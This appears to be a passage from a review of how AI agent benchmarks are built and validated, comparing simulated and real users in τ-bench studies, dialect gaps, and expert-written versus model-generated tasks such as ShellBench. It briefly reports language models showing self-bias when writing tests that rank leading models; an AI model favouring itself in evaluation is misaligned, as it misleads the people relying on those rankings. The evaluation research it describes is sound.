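People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33 percent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues argue that the check misses much of what users care about. However, customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied even when the assistant has made the wrong booking or given a refund that the policy forbids. Some conversations that passed probably got poor ratings because the assistant correctly refused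 a request, and known faults in the original τ-bench tasks may explain other disagreements.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied whether simulation works equally well for different groups of people. It first kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the user. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulated user can therefore shift a score as much as a new version of the assistant might.

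They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many times out of five GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated user. In the table, the gap is the difference between success rates with simulated and real users, averaged across the levels.

| Participants | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
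| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects was statistically significant and was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. The differences between countries were not significant. A test with one standard simulated user would not detect the difference between dialects at all.

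The overall success rate with US participants was 45.2 percent. The six levels average 50 percent in simulation, so the overall estimate was about 5 points too high. The errors at individual levels were larger but partly canceled out. The assistant succeeded with 30.8 percent of people on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and with 39.0 percent on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Chance explains some of this pattern, because an assistant with a true success rate of 20 percent will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The tasks in the lowest level are therefore probably a little easier than they appear.

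Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated users and 24.5 percent of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 62 percent of the failures with people, often because of a misunderstanding or because the person followed only part of the brief.

Both studies are limited because their participants were acting out someone else's wishes. A participant who forgets the second item in a brief will fail the check, while a customer with a real air purifier to return is less likely to forget what she wants. Assistants could therefore succeed more often with real customers than either study found. But Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which people played their roles badly, which may have removed some of the most confused users.

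Each study also tested people with only one assistant, so neither shows whether simulated users rank assistants correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many assistants in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. That set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard cases. The same procedure would work for generated tasks.

### Who should write the tasks?

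Gill and colleagues advise against relying on language models to write new benchmarks for now, especially if developers check only validity. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of spreadsheet work, shows what experts can contribute. Professionals began with work in which leading models had failed them, wrote each request as they would put it to a colleague, and prepared a file to go with it. Every task then went through three rounds of review. A generator has no information about such failures unless someone supplies it. But like the filters that Phang and colleagues studied, this approach may be unfair to the models whose failures it starts from.

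In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), experts caught mistakes in both the automatically built programming tasks and the grading. Three engineers rated a random sample of 30 tasks. They considered 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor, and four of the poor ones were unclear or left out necessary information. The engineers also found five wrong verdicts by the model that graded the solutions, all of which failed an agent for omitting a detail that the task never mentioned. Only one engineer rated each task, and with a sample of 30, the true share of poor tasks could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent.

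One argument for generating tasks is that it costs less than having people write them. Majurski and Matuszek spent about $16 per run with their most expensive model, split evenly between writing a test and administering it. People are expensive even as checkers, and Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 to collect 1,242 answers to questions. Generation can also improve coverage. Gill and colleagues note that human writers who earn more by working faster tend to reuse the same patterns, and the older airline tasks are also repetitive. When a test becomes too easy for models, a generator can replace it cheaply, while a team of experts would have to start again.

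Tests written by language models may be accurate enough to choose among models of clearly different quality, but they are riskier for deciding which of the leading models is best. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, tests written by the three leading models all ranked three weaker open models in the same order, with little bias apart from GPT-4.1's bias toward Qwen3-32B. Self-bias did change the order when the leading models themselves were ranked.

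Experts can also shape a test without writing every task. They can decide which rules matter, which mistakes are serious and which outcomes are acceptable, then use a program to generate the variations. Barres and colleagues made their telecom tasks in much this way. This approach addresses the biggest weakness of generated tests, wrong or incomplete answers, with much less work than writing each task by hand. It doesn't show how often real users make such requests.

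*ShellBench* (2026) starts from real requests that people made for personal purposes. The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops an open-source AI agent, created it with several partners. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, describes its tasks as derived from patterns in real, anonymized conversations with AI. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, the 100 tasks have short requests and untidy workspaces containing emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets. Even agents that use the leading models fail to complete about four tasks in ten.

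AutomationBench makes its workflows difficult by adding misleading records and company rules. Its tasks can cover situations that are rare in real use but in which mistakes would be serious. ShellBench's tasks are more likely to have a believable purpose, because each reflects something that people have asked for. Its developers still had to turn those requests into tasks with files and a scoring method, so the tasks can have the same flaws as any others. The requests also come from people who already use AI, and may not include errands that people don't yet trust an assistant to do.
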